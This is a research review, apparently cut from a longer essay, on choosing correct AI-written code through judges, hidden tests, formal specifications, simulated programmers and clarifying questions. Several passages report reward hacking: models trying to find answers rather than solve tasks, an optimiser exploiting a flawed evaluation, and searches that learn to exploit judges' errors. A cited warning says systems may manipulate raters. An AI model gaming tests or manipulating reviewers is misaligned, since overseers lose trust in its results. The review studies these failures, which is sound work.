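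| Most common answer, with no judge | 46% |
| Judge with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 29% |
| At random | 21% |

Choosing the most common answer worked better than relying on a judge that was right 70 per cent of the time. Counting is harder with programs, because they can be written in many different ways, but a system can count how many candidates produce the same outputs.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models keep trying until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. Some of the weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When the researchers subtracted points for wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a large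 enough penalty it was sometimes zero. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after ten are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

These models are old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its false accepts on three benchmarks. Generating more candidates also helps little if the tests don't separate right programs from wrong ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small coding model wrote up to 500 programs per task. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, about 80 per cent of tasks had at least one correct program among the candidates, but the selection method picked a correct one for only 55 per cent. Even perfect use of the test results would have raised that to 62 per cent, because right and wrong programs often behaved identically on the tests.

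In Li's results, the judges accepted wrong changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than wrong changes from the weaker half on the same issues. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. Nobody had trained these agents to please these judges, so an agent can apparently become more convincing just by becoming more capable. Flawed tests may explain some of the difference, if more of the stronger agents' supposed failures were valid changes.

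This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong. Suppose a weak agent is right 20 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 10 per cent of its failures, while a strong agent is right 75 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 70 per cent of its failures. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of right programs from both, then 69 per cent of the weak agent's accepted programs are right, and 79 per cent of the strong agent's. The strong agent is still the better choice, but using the judge raises its share of right programs by only 4 percentage points, compared with 49 for the weak agent.

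Companies also train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests, which is selection on a much larger scale. To examine whether such models look for shortcuts, Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. The models worked in an isolated environment from which the solutions had been removed. Nearly every model tried at least once to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some of the behaviour Gui counts could be ordinary exploration, and the study measures attempts rather than successes. Sakana AI's kernel optimiser had already shown that such attempts can succeed when the evaluation has a flaw.

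### Smaller searches and more varied judges

The simplest remedy is to search less. The siren worlds post proposes choosing at random among the acceptable options, or searching only a small set of realistic ones. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable option, and the post's author preferred this to picking the best of a thousand random worlds.

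Taking the first acceptable program avoids favouring extreme scores, but it does not change the base rate. In the example with one right program in 100, the first program the judge accepts has a 16 per cent chance of being right, however long the search takes. A better generator would help more. If half the candidates were right, 95 per cent of the programs the same judge accepted would be right.

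Picking the best of several candidates can still work well if the number of candidates is well chosen. To choose it, someone has to get true verdicts on the winners of searches of different sizes and stop increasing the number when quality stops rising. JetBrains' engineers did part of this when they tried AlphaEvolve's best candidates in the full product.

Using varied judges helps to the extent that their mistakes differ, and Kohli's panel suggests that the mistakes of models from different companies don't differ enough. Judges that use different evidence may do better. A test runs the program, a reward model predicts what people like, and a proof tool checks a specification. These judges can still fail together if they all rely on the same misreading of the request, but a bug that is hard to see in the code may be obvious when the program runs. Seeing the results of a run doesn't always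 help a model judge much, though. When Farrag showed the judges the results of running each requirement's own examples, false rejections fell by only 1.5 points, and by less after the labels were corrected.

Different judges can also work in stages. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, used quick filters to discard obviously wrong programs, including some that a reward model would have ranked highly, and then used the reward model to rank the rest. This was nearly 12 times as fast as running the full tests on every program, but accuracy fell by about 8 per cent because the reward model's ranking is a weaker check than the full tests.

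### Fresh verdicts and hidden tests

If the search has learned to exploit a judge's mistakes, the judge's builders can collect human verdicts on the latest programs and retrain it. Suppose the programmer giving the verdicts notices that the winning function mishandles capital letters. The retrained judge rejects such functions, but the next search may find one that mishandles stray spaces. Each round removes a kind of mistake that the programmer noticed, so the number of rounds needed depends on how many kinds there are. Faults that the programmer also misses will remain.

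Li's study gives indirect evidence that the verdicts need to be fresh. A common way to correct for a judge's errors is to measure them on an old version of an agent and use them to adjust the judge's scores for the new version. In Li's data, this raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong programs. For GPT-6 Sol that difference is about 0.38, so if the judge's errors shift by five points between versions, the corrected figure is off by about 13 points.

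Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current output instead. The judge reduces this work only slightly: with 80 checked tasks, adding its verdicts made the estimate just 5 per cent more precise, measured by the width of the interval. (Which programs a person should check is a separate question.)

Hidden tests are a safeguard that takes less work. They are kept out of the search, so it can't adapt to them. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 493 new tests for a set of real software tasks rejected 264 (55 per cent) of the 484 changes that the existing tests had wrongly accepted. The researchers kept a new test only if the known correct solutions passed it. They added no tests for 81 tasks, mostly because they had no second correct solution to check a test against.

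That precaution matters because stricter tests can reject good programs, while looser ones let bad programs through. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the first tests that a language model wrote rejected 68 to 81 per cent of correct changes, depending on which agent wrote the changes. Loosening the tests cut that share by 32 to 34 percentage points but raised the share of wrong changes that passed by 16 to 18. Writing more tests of the same kind may not help. In *Verification Trap* (2026), where a system chose among 64 programs for requests that contained a false premise, extra tests from the same verifier made little difference.

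Hidden tests also lose their value if the system discards every candidate that fails them and tries again, because they become part of the judge and the search starts to select for passing them too. The siren worlds post makes this point about any series of filters, arguing that if candidates have to pass a summary, an automatic check and a brief human inspection, the search will find something that passes all three. A team can avoid this by running the hidden tests once, on the final program, and writing new ones if that program fails.

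A hidden test for the mailing list could check that only one of Rosa's two rows remains, but whoever writes the test also has to decide which row to keep.

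## Can a simulated programmer tell whether the specification itself is right?

A hidden test specifies which of Rosa's rows to keep for one particular list. A formal specification could do so for every list, and a proof tool could then check each program against it without asking a judge. The tool turns the program and its specification into logical statements, then looks for a proof that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But somebody still has to decide what the specification says, and the proof doesn't help with that decision.

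### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A proof tool will confirm that the function is correct by this specification for every input.

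The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. This is easy to get wrong. For the input 3, 1, 1, a condition that ignores repeated numbers would accept an output with only one 1.

| What the specification requires besides ascending order | Wrong outputs it still allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | an empty list, or 5, 6 |
| The same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
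| The same numbers, however often each occurs | 1, 3 |
| Each number as often as in the input | none |

The last version allows exactly one output for any list of numbers, but it can allow more than one for a list of records. If the function sorts the mailing list by name, for example, either of the two Omars can come first. That matters if the next step keeps only the first record for each name.

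The proof can't reveal the gap, because it succeeds. A tester could find it by taking an input with a known answer, swapping in a wrong answer and seeing whether the specification allows it. They could also write the simplest program that would pass. Both methods depend on someone recognising a wrong output, but nearly anyone can do that for sorting. A simulated programmer could catch this mistake without any information about the particular programmer it copies.

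### How often machine-written specifications are wrong

Some machine-written specifications have much larger gaps. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, a function's *postconditions* state what must be true of its output. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on short exercises from the HumanEval benchmark. The proof tool accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 5.3 per cent of those had any postcondition. For the rest, the proof could show, for example, that the program finishes, but not that its answer is right. The worked example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the result is better evidence about acceptance rates than about what the model can do.

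In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java functions that had passed a proof tool, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, and in 5.6 per cent the model had changed the code. Only 35.6 per cent both allowed most correct outputs and ruled out most wrong ones. One function swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. Its specification required a small letter to become some capital letter, so turning b into Q would have passed. It also excluded valid inputs such as the plus sign.

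Many of those models are old. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 real GitHub issues, using three proof tools. A panel of model auditors passed 56 per cent of the specifications on average. By far the most common fault, found in 42.5 per cent, was omitting part of the required behaviour. The specifications covered too few functions, though they were mostly right about the ones they covered.

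The same study measured how much a correct specification helps. Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 per cent of the issues unaided, 83.8 to 85.6 per cent when it wrote its own specification first, and 95.1 per cent when given a correct one. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the resolution rate was still 6.9 points higher with a specification than with that information alone. The model that wrote the correct specifications had seen the accepted fix and the hidden tests, so it presumably had information about the intent that the issue didn't contain. That would explain why Opus 4.8 gained nothing from writing its own.

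A model that also sees faulty code may write the fault into the specification, much as it does with tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a plain-language requirement and one of 903 incorrect C programs. If the specification is good, the proof that the program meets it should fail. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification classified as faithful to the requirement. GPT-5.5's specifications let only 33 of the incorrect programs pass, but in 27 of those cases the specification reproduced the bug. The study turned off the models' extended reasoning, and its automatic checks couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications, so the true share of faithful ones may be higher.

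Human-written specifications aren't a safe standard either. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems with human-written specifications. The agents found 80 of the specifications faulty, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 48 cases the fault was a slip in the formal language, such as writing "P and Q" for "if P then Q". With this slip, a mailing-list specification meant to say "if two rows have the same address, remove one" would say that every two rows have the same address and one is removed, which no ordinary list could satisfy. Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the plain-language description.

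Models may now write better specifications than people for short, fully described exercises. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) generated specifications for 188 such problems and found that 5 (2.6 per cent) departed from the intended meaning. Of the benchmark's 189 human-written specifications, 16 had faults. Models do worse on harder problems. In *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of competition problems but correct specifications for only 57.2 per cent.

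An incomplete specification can still be useful. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J. The danger is treating a proof against such a specification as proof that the whole program is correct.

### Can a system learn to write the specification?

jacobt's LessWrong post *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* led to an early argument about this problem. In the proposed design, a person supplies a problem as a scoring program, and the system searches for the answer with the highest score. It improves itself the same way, replacing its own code whenever a new version does better on a set of training problems, with a penalty for length.

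In the post's sample problem, the system must choose some of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 so that they add up to zero. The scorer, about a dozen lines long, adds the chosen numbers and returns 1 if the total is zero. It requires at least one number, which rules out the empty answer that defeated the sorting specification. But it allows repeats, so −3 three times and 9 once also gets full marks, although puzzles of this kind normally allow each number only once. The post's sample solution is also wrong. It gives the positions of 4, 5, −5 and −6, which add up to −2, so the scorer would reject it.

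A commenter objected that "the act of software engineering is the creation of a specification". On this view, coding only translates the specification for the computer and exposes holes in it, so a system that needs a finished specification leaves most of the work to someone else. jacobt agreed that software engineering in this sense is harder, and suggested that a system might learn it from many pairs of English descriptions and specifications, by looking for a simple function that turns the descriptions into the specifications.

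Language models now do something close to this. Examples can teach a model what nearly everyone means, such as that sorting a list shouldn't lose any of it, but not which specification a particular person wants when the same English fits several. The mailing-list request fits at least eight, and a function given only that sentence can't distinguish one programmer from another. A simulated programmer also has the person's record, which helps if the record covers capital letters or Rosa's surname. The examples used to teach the model may also be wrong, as half of CLEVER's were.

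jacobt also warned about designs written to win high human ratings. They would reflect people's biases, and the system might use "manipulative tactics" to make them more convincing. The post offered no remedy short of working out what people would want under better conditions, the idea behind indirect normativity.

The warning applies to specifications too. If a system proposes many specifications and keeps the one that the simulated programmer rates highest, a short, tidy one that never mentions capital letters may well beat a longer one that does. The real programmer might not notice the omission, since participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment recognised only about half of the wrong assertions.

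### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested much like a program. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) starts from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A specification that rejects any correct output is too strict. The tester then alters each output in up to five ways, for example by dropping a number from a list, and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects. A low share suggests that the specification is too weak. The method doesn't need a program, so it can find a bad specification before anyone writes code.

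One specification in the study described a function that finds the numbers two lists share. It required every number in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct output is 4, 5, but the specification would also allow 4 alone, 5 alone or an empty list. It rejected 60 per cent of the altered outputs. People had labelled this specification "strong", and the test found at least two others labelled "strong" that were too weak. The prototype checked only 64 of the 153 specifications, partly because the proof tool did not work well with some kinds of definition.

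Other tests of a specification alter the program. Ma and colleagues accepted a specification into their benchmark only if the original buggy code failed against it. They also changed the corrected code one operator at a time and required most of these broken versions to fail.

Every such test needs a source of correct behaviour, and the sources differ.

| Study | Source of the correct examples | Weakness |
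|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | the exercises' own tests, three for each | people had miscopied some, giving 5 cubed as 25 |
| Misu and colleagues | running a reference program | any bug in that program counts as correct |
| Ma and colleagues | the project's accepted fix and tests | available only after someone has solved the problem |
| Feng and colleagues | mostly the model that wrote the specification | the model can make the same mistake twice |

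In the first three, a person had already decided what the function should do. The fourth needs no person, and it still caught two of the seven faulty specifications that a model judge had approved. Three of the five it missed were too strict in unusual cases, and the model's own examples happened to satisfy them. Feng and colleagues' tests found 13 faulty human-written specifications in nine minutes using examples from the benchmarks instead. Comparing specifications by formal proof took about eight hours on the same benchmark.

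Suppose our programmer's mailing-list specification has three conditions. No two output rows share an address (ignoring capitals), every address in the input still appears, and every output row is an exact copy of an input row. The programmer says that the correct output for the four-row list is row 3 followed by row 4, the newer record for each person. A tester tries five alterations:

| Altered output | Does the specification reject it? |
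|---|---|
| An empty list | yes |
| Row 3 only | yes |
| Row 3 and an invented row for Omar | yes |
| Row 1, then row 4 | no |
| Row 4, then row 3 | no |

The specification rules out three of the five. Allowing row 1 is a fault, because the programmer wants Rosa's newer record. Allowing the rows in the other order is a fault only if order matters. The test shows that the specification leaves both points open, but it doesn't show whether the programmer meant it to. Feng and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that each input has a single correct output, which is reasonable for their exercises but not for most requests.

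Besides finding 80 faulty specifications, the agents that audited CLEVER met the same difficulty in 13 problems, where their own specification differed from the benchmark's but both were defensible. Most such differences concerned which inputs the function should handle. A machine can often show that a specification contradicts its description, but when the description supports two readings, only the person who wrote it can say which one they meant.

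### When people change their criteria

That person may not know yet either. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. In most sessions, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners chose criteria, often from a list suggested by another model, and marked outputs as good or bad. The system then selected checks that matched their marks.

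Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier marks. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another said. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Participants had to mark outputs to find out what criteria they were marking by.

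Individual participants also differed. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but for a tweet containing #Nike, one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to keep the word without the # symbol. The system gave both the same check, which looked only for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

This was a small study with sessions of about an hour. The change from "all" to "most" may mean that participants discovered what they really wanted, or that they lowered their standards to what the model could do. A programmer who accepts a sorted list because every candidate sorts may be lowering their standards, but a simulated programmer trained on those verdicts couldn't tell which had happened.

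Later work suggests that drift also happens over longer periods, and that it may slow down. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected two waves of human ratings of AI-generated ideas, with control ideas to measure any change in the raters' standards. Without this correction, a system can seem to have improved when only the standards have changed. The study had fitted a model evaluator to the first wave of ratings, and such an evaluator keeps applying the old standards until someone refits it. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive in an early review, but made no major structural changes after using the finished chatbot. Perhaps they had already seen enough output.

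A model can revise criteria too. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of outputs during training and propose new criteria. For example, the model added requirements for evidence and practicality, and a rule against unnecessary detail. Most people would probably want these changes, but a copy of one programmer would also have to make the changes that only that programmer would make.

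### A case the programmer never considered

Suppose the mailing list has a fifth row: Omar Haddad, omar+news@example.org, added in 2026. Many mail services ignore a plus sign and any text between it and the @, so this address may well lead to the same mailbox as the other two. Our programmer has never thought about plus signs. The specification treats the address as new, so if the mailbox is the same, Omar will get every mailing twice. The specification needs a decision about plus signs, and there are three ways to get one.

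The copy extrapolates from past decisions. It could reason that someone who ignores capital letters cares about which mailbox an address reaches rather than how it is spelled, and merge the rows. Or it could reason that Omar added "+news" on purpose, perhaps to sort his mail, and keep both. The record contains no evidence about plus signs, so the choice depends on which past decision seems most similar.

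To test this answer, someone could collect unusual cases that the copy hasn't seen and have the programmer decide them first. The informative cases are again those where the copy and a model of the average programmer predict different decisions. If the copy is right about nine out of ten such cases, luck is an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would do at least as well only about 1 per cent of the time. If it is right about six, coin tosses would do at least as well 38 per cent of the time, and there is little reason to think that the copy reflects how this programmer decides. Good results on spelling questions also wouldn't show that the copy can predict decisions about surnames.

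Giving the simulated programmer more time to deliberate is most useful for finding cases that the specification handles badly. If it thinks of plus signs, or of a program that returns an empty list, a tester can confirm the gap by running an example. Extra time helps less with choosing between two reasonable rules, because no example can show which is right.

Experiments with general models suggest the same division. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for all the admissible readings of 105 problems and got 290 candidate specifications. Among the 80 problems with sound reference specifications, this raised the number Claude matched only from 61 to 65. In Wang and colleagues' study, several rounds of revision raised the share of wrong programs that had a faithful specification from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent overall. But GPT-5.5 did best after the first round and then got worse, apparently because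 it couldn't detect when its specification was already right.

A fair test would give the programmer time to think as well. The programmer would decide about row 5 at once and again after an hour's thought, and two versions of the copy would do the same. Longer deliberation is worthwhile if the copy's later answer predicts the programmer's later answer better than its first answer does. If several runs of the copy disagree, the programmer probably has no settled view.

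Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that puts questions to the real user. It generates several programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree, then shows the user one such input with a possible output. The user answers yes, no or undefined. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, the question might be whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40 to 84 per cent.

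For row 5, someone could show the programmer Omar's three rows and ask which of them the output should contain. The answer has an authority that neither kind of prediction has, but it may not last. The programmer may say "merge them" and then change their mind after realising that Omar set up the second address for a reason. To check, someone could ask the question both as a general rule about plus signs and as a choice between two finished lists, then repeat it a week later. If the answer stays the same, it can go into the specification. If it changes with the wording, the programmer was probably deciding on the spot, and should see some real output before anyone writes the rule down. "Undefined" is also a useful answer, because it means the specification should leave the point open.

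Asking works only if somebody notices there is something to ask. If every program TiCoder generates treats omar+news@example.org as a new address, the programs agree, so row 5 prompts no question. A simulated programmer trained on a lot of text about email might well raise the question of whether the address is new.

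## How should a real programmer's checks be combined with simulated ones?

A question like the one about Omar's plus sign takes a programmer perhaps a minute to answer. Reviewing a finished program takes far longer, so a simulated programmer saves time mainly by making some of those reviews unnecessary.

### How much time it saves

Suppose generating a program takes 10 minutes and a human review takes 50, so each program takes an hour. If a simulated programmer reviews every program in one minute and a real one reviews only one program in five, the average time per program falls to 10 + 1 + 50/5 = 21 minutes, which is almost three times as fast.

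Even if faster computers cut the time for generation and simulated review to zero, human review would still average 10 minutes per program, so the process could be at most six times as fast as it was originally.

| Programs a person reviews | Average time per program | Speed-up | Speed-up if the machine's work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no simulated review | 60 minutes | 1 | 1.2 |
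| One in 5 | 21 minutes | 2.9 | 6 |
| One in 20 | 13.5 minutes | 4.4 | 24 |
| One in 100 | 11.5 minutes | 5.2 | 120 |
| None | 11 minutes | 5.5 | no limit |

With these times, going from one human review in 20 programs to none saves only 2.5 minutes per program, because generation accounts for most of the remaining time. Dropping the last human reviews becomes tempting only if generation gets much faster.

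Reviewing a random fifth of the programs does little to improve the batch directly. Suppose 10 per cent of the programs that the simulated programmer accepts are wrong, and the real programmer notices half the faults in the programs they review, roughly as people did in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The reviews then remove one wrong program in ten, and about 9 per cent of the rest are still wrong. The choice of programs to review therefore matters a lot, as does how much the programmer can settle before the review.

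### Questions that separate the candidates

TiCoder, the system that asks users yes-or-no questions about examples, gets information from the programmer before they read any code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
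2. The computer runs every test on every candidate.
3. TiCoder shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly.
4. The user says whether a correct program should pass the test, or that the function isn't defined for that input. In one version, a user who rejects the proposed output also supplies the right one.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and returns to step 3, until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions.
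6. The user gets the approved tests and the remaining candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests each one passes.

If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score in step 3 is

min(a, b) / max(a, b)

An even split scores 1 and eliminates half the candidates whatever the user says. A test that every candidate passes scores 0.

The eight versions of the mailing-list function each return a different output for the full four-row list, so a test on that list passes one version and fails seven. It scores only 0.14, and a "no" from the programmer would leave seven candidates. Rows 2 and 4 on their own are a better input, because four versions return Omar's older record and four return the newer. A question about rows 1 and 3 then settles how to treat capital letters, and one about rows 1 and 2 settles the order, so three answers are enough to pick one version.

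In the user study, 15 participants each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five suggested programs, four of them faulty, and the participant had to find the correct one. (Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 worked in academia.)

| What participants did first | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
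| Judged two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between 40 and 84 per cent was statistically significant. The researchers had also picked tests that would remove one or two of the five programs, so the study shows how useful good questions are but not how reliably TiCoder finds them.

People found it harder to supply an output than to judge one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 agreed, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

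To test the method on hundreds of exercises, the researchers simulated the user with each exercise's reference program. They report that when the simulated user supplied outputs, the share of exercises with a correct top-ranked program rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five questions. Their detailed results show a smaller average gain of about 33.5 points across all seven models and both sets of exercises, and about 44 points for the four models with the lowest starting scores. GPT-4-turbo improved from 69.8 to 85.7 per cent on the MBPP exercises. At least one of its 100 candidates was right for 86.9 per cent of them, so better selection could have added at most 1.2 points.

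These figures show how much correct answers help, and Fakhoury and colleagues call them an upper bound on what real users would achieve. A person might not know the hundredth prime number, for example, or might answer hastily. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a reference program settles questions a user may find ambiguous, such as the one about capital letters.

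### When every candidate makes the same mistake

TiCoder's questions can cover only differences among its candidate programs. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often candidates do not differ. They took programming exercises whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had three models write ten programs for each. In 23 to 55 per cent of cases on the altered MBPP exercises, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong, compared with about 10 per cent for the original descriptions.

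One original exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of either kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number. Sampling more programs helps, but a system would need about 300 per task to be 95 per cent confident that any missed reading has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing.

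Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks a question whenever the candidate programs disagree. With GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous exercises, the questions raised the success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent. But the share of exercises on which all the programs agreed on a wrong answer also rose, from 23.0 per cent before any question to 37.3 per cent after one. A question about a small difference can make the programs agree without correcting a larger misreading that they all share.

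*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) addresses this by creating the disagreement deliberately. A model first lists the decisions that a request leaves open. For each decision, it writes two throwaway programs that differ on it, and the computer looks for an input on which their outputs differ. The programmer picks an output, and the system keeps the input and the answer as both an instruction and a test. For the mailing list, the model would have to list the treatment of plus signs as an open decision. It could then write one function that merges omar+news@example.org with Omar's other rows and one that doesn't, and show the programmer both results.

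Mitsui tried this with two models on 40 tasks, each with one planted decision. One model produced an example that correctly identified the decision for 85 per cent of the tasks, and the other did so for 90 per cent. Of the ordinary model-written test suites, 43 per cent contained no test that touched the decision.

A model can easily name open decisions, but it tends to name too many. When Mitsui had a model review ten of the requests for ambiguities, three times each, it found the planted decision every time. But a typical review listed seven points, and only about 17 per cent of the points concerned the planted decision. A programmer who had to answer seven questions about every small function would soon stop reading them. A simulated programmer could answer the questions that the record clearly covers, such as whether to keep the list's order, and pass the rest to the real one.

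### Whether agents know when to ask

A coding agent that works alone for an hour has to decide when to interrupt the programmer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE*, using shortened versions of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. A language model that could see the full issue played the user. When the instructions required agents to ask questions, their success rates rose by up to 74 per cent compared with working from the shortened issue alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at using the answers, reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had when given the full issue.

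In a second experiment, agents got either the full or the short issue and could choose whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 per cent of the short issues when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. When told that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18 per cent of the short issues and asked needlessly about 3 per cent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions.

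Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the decision harder in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by removing or obscuring three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half in software projects and half in database queries. A task might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that looked up stored answers. The table gives results for two of the four models. Success means at least one correct solution in three attempts.

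| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it must decide what to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

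The drop is steep partly because a solution needs every gap filled. An agent that independently notices each of four gaps with probability 0.6 notices all four only 13 per cent of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests need a question.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, penalises both missed gaps and pointless questions. If R is the share of gaps the agent asks about and P is the share of its questions that concern a gap, then

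Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall (R) of 0.8 but a precision (P) of only 0.08, so it scores 0.145. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.575 on databases and 0.299 on software.

Having the model ask all its questions at the start wouldn't work either. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it could just read the task's description. Most gaps became visible after the work had begun, so a programmer who is available only at the start will miss many of the important questions.

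The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and training can improve how well a model asks questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions about a gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It got better at asking and at solving the tasks, and training on databases also helped with software. But the problem persists with later models. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents built on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that asks whenever candidates disagree asks many unnecessary ones.

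### Correcting the average verdict

Questions about intent don't show how reliable the simulated programmer's verdicts are. For that, the real programmer has to judge some of the same finished programs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many predictions from a model with a small number of trusted measurements. Let f be 1 if the simulated judge accepts a program and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the programmer. If the judge sees all N programs and the programmer reviews n of them, the estimated share that the programmer would accept is

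(average of f over all N) − (average of f − Y over the n reviewed)

Suppose the simulated judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 programs, and a real programmer reviews 200 of them chosen at random. The judge accepted 80 per cent of these 200, but the programmer accepts 65 per cent. The judge's rate on the sample is 15 points too high, so we estimate that the programmer would accept 80 − 15 = 65 per cent of all 10,000.

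The answer here equals the programmer's own rate because the judge happened to accept the same share of the sample as of the whole collection. If the judge had accepted 84 per cent of the sample, the sample would probably have been slightly better than average. The formula corrects for this and gives 80 − (84 − 65) = 61 per cent.

The judge's other contribution is precision. The 95 per cent margin of error is

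1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

With the programmer's 200 verdicts alone, the margin would be 6.6 points either way. If the programmer rejects 30 programs that the judge accepted and agrees with it on the rest, the formula narrows the margin to 5.0 points, which would take about 350 reviews without the judge. But the same 15-point gap could come from the judge wrongly accepting 50 programs and wrongly rejecting 20. The margin would then be 8.0 points, wider than without the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number λ, which can be 0 if the judge is useless. With a good choice of λ, the judge never makes the estimate less precise.

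The sample must be random because the formula assumes that the judge's errors in the sample are typical of its errors elsewhere. Suppose the programmer instead reviews the 200 most suspicious-looking programs and accepts 30 per cent of them, while the judge accepted 70 per cent. The formula would give 80 − 40 = 40 per cent, far below the true rate of 65 per cent. Li's results suggest that the programmer also needs a new sample after every update to the coding agent.

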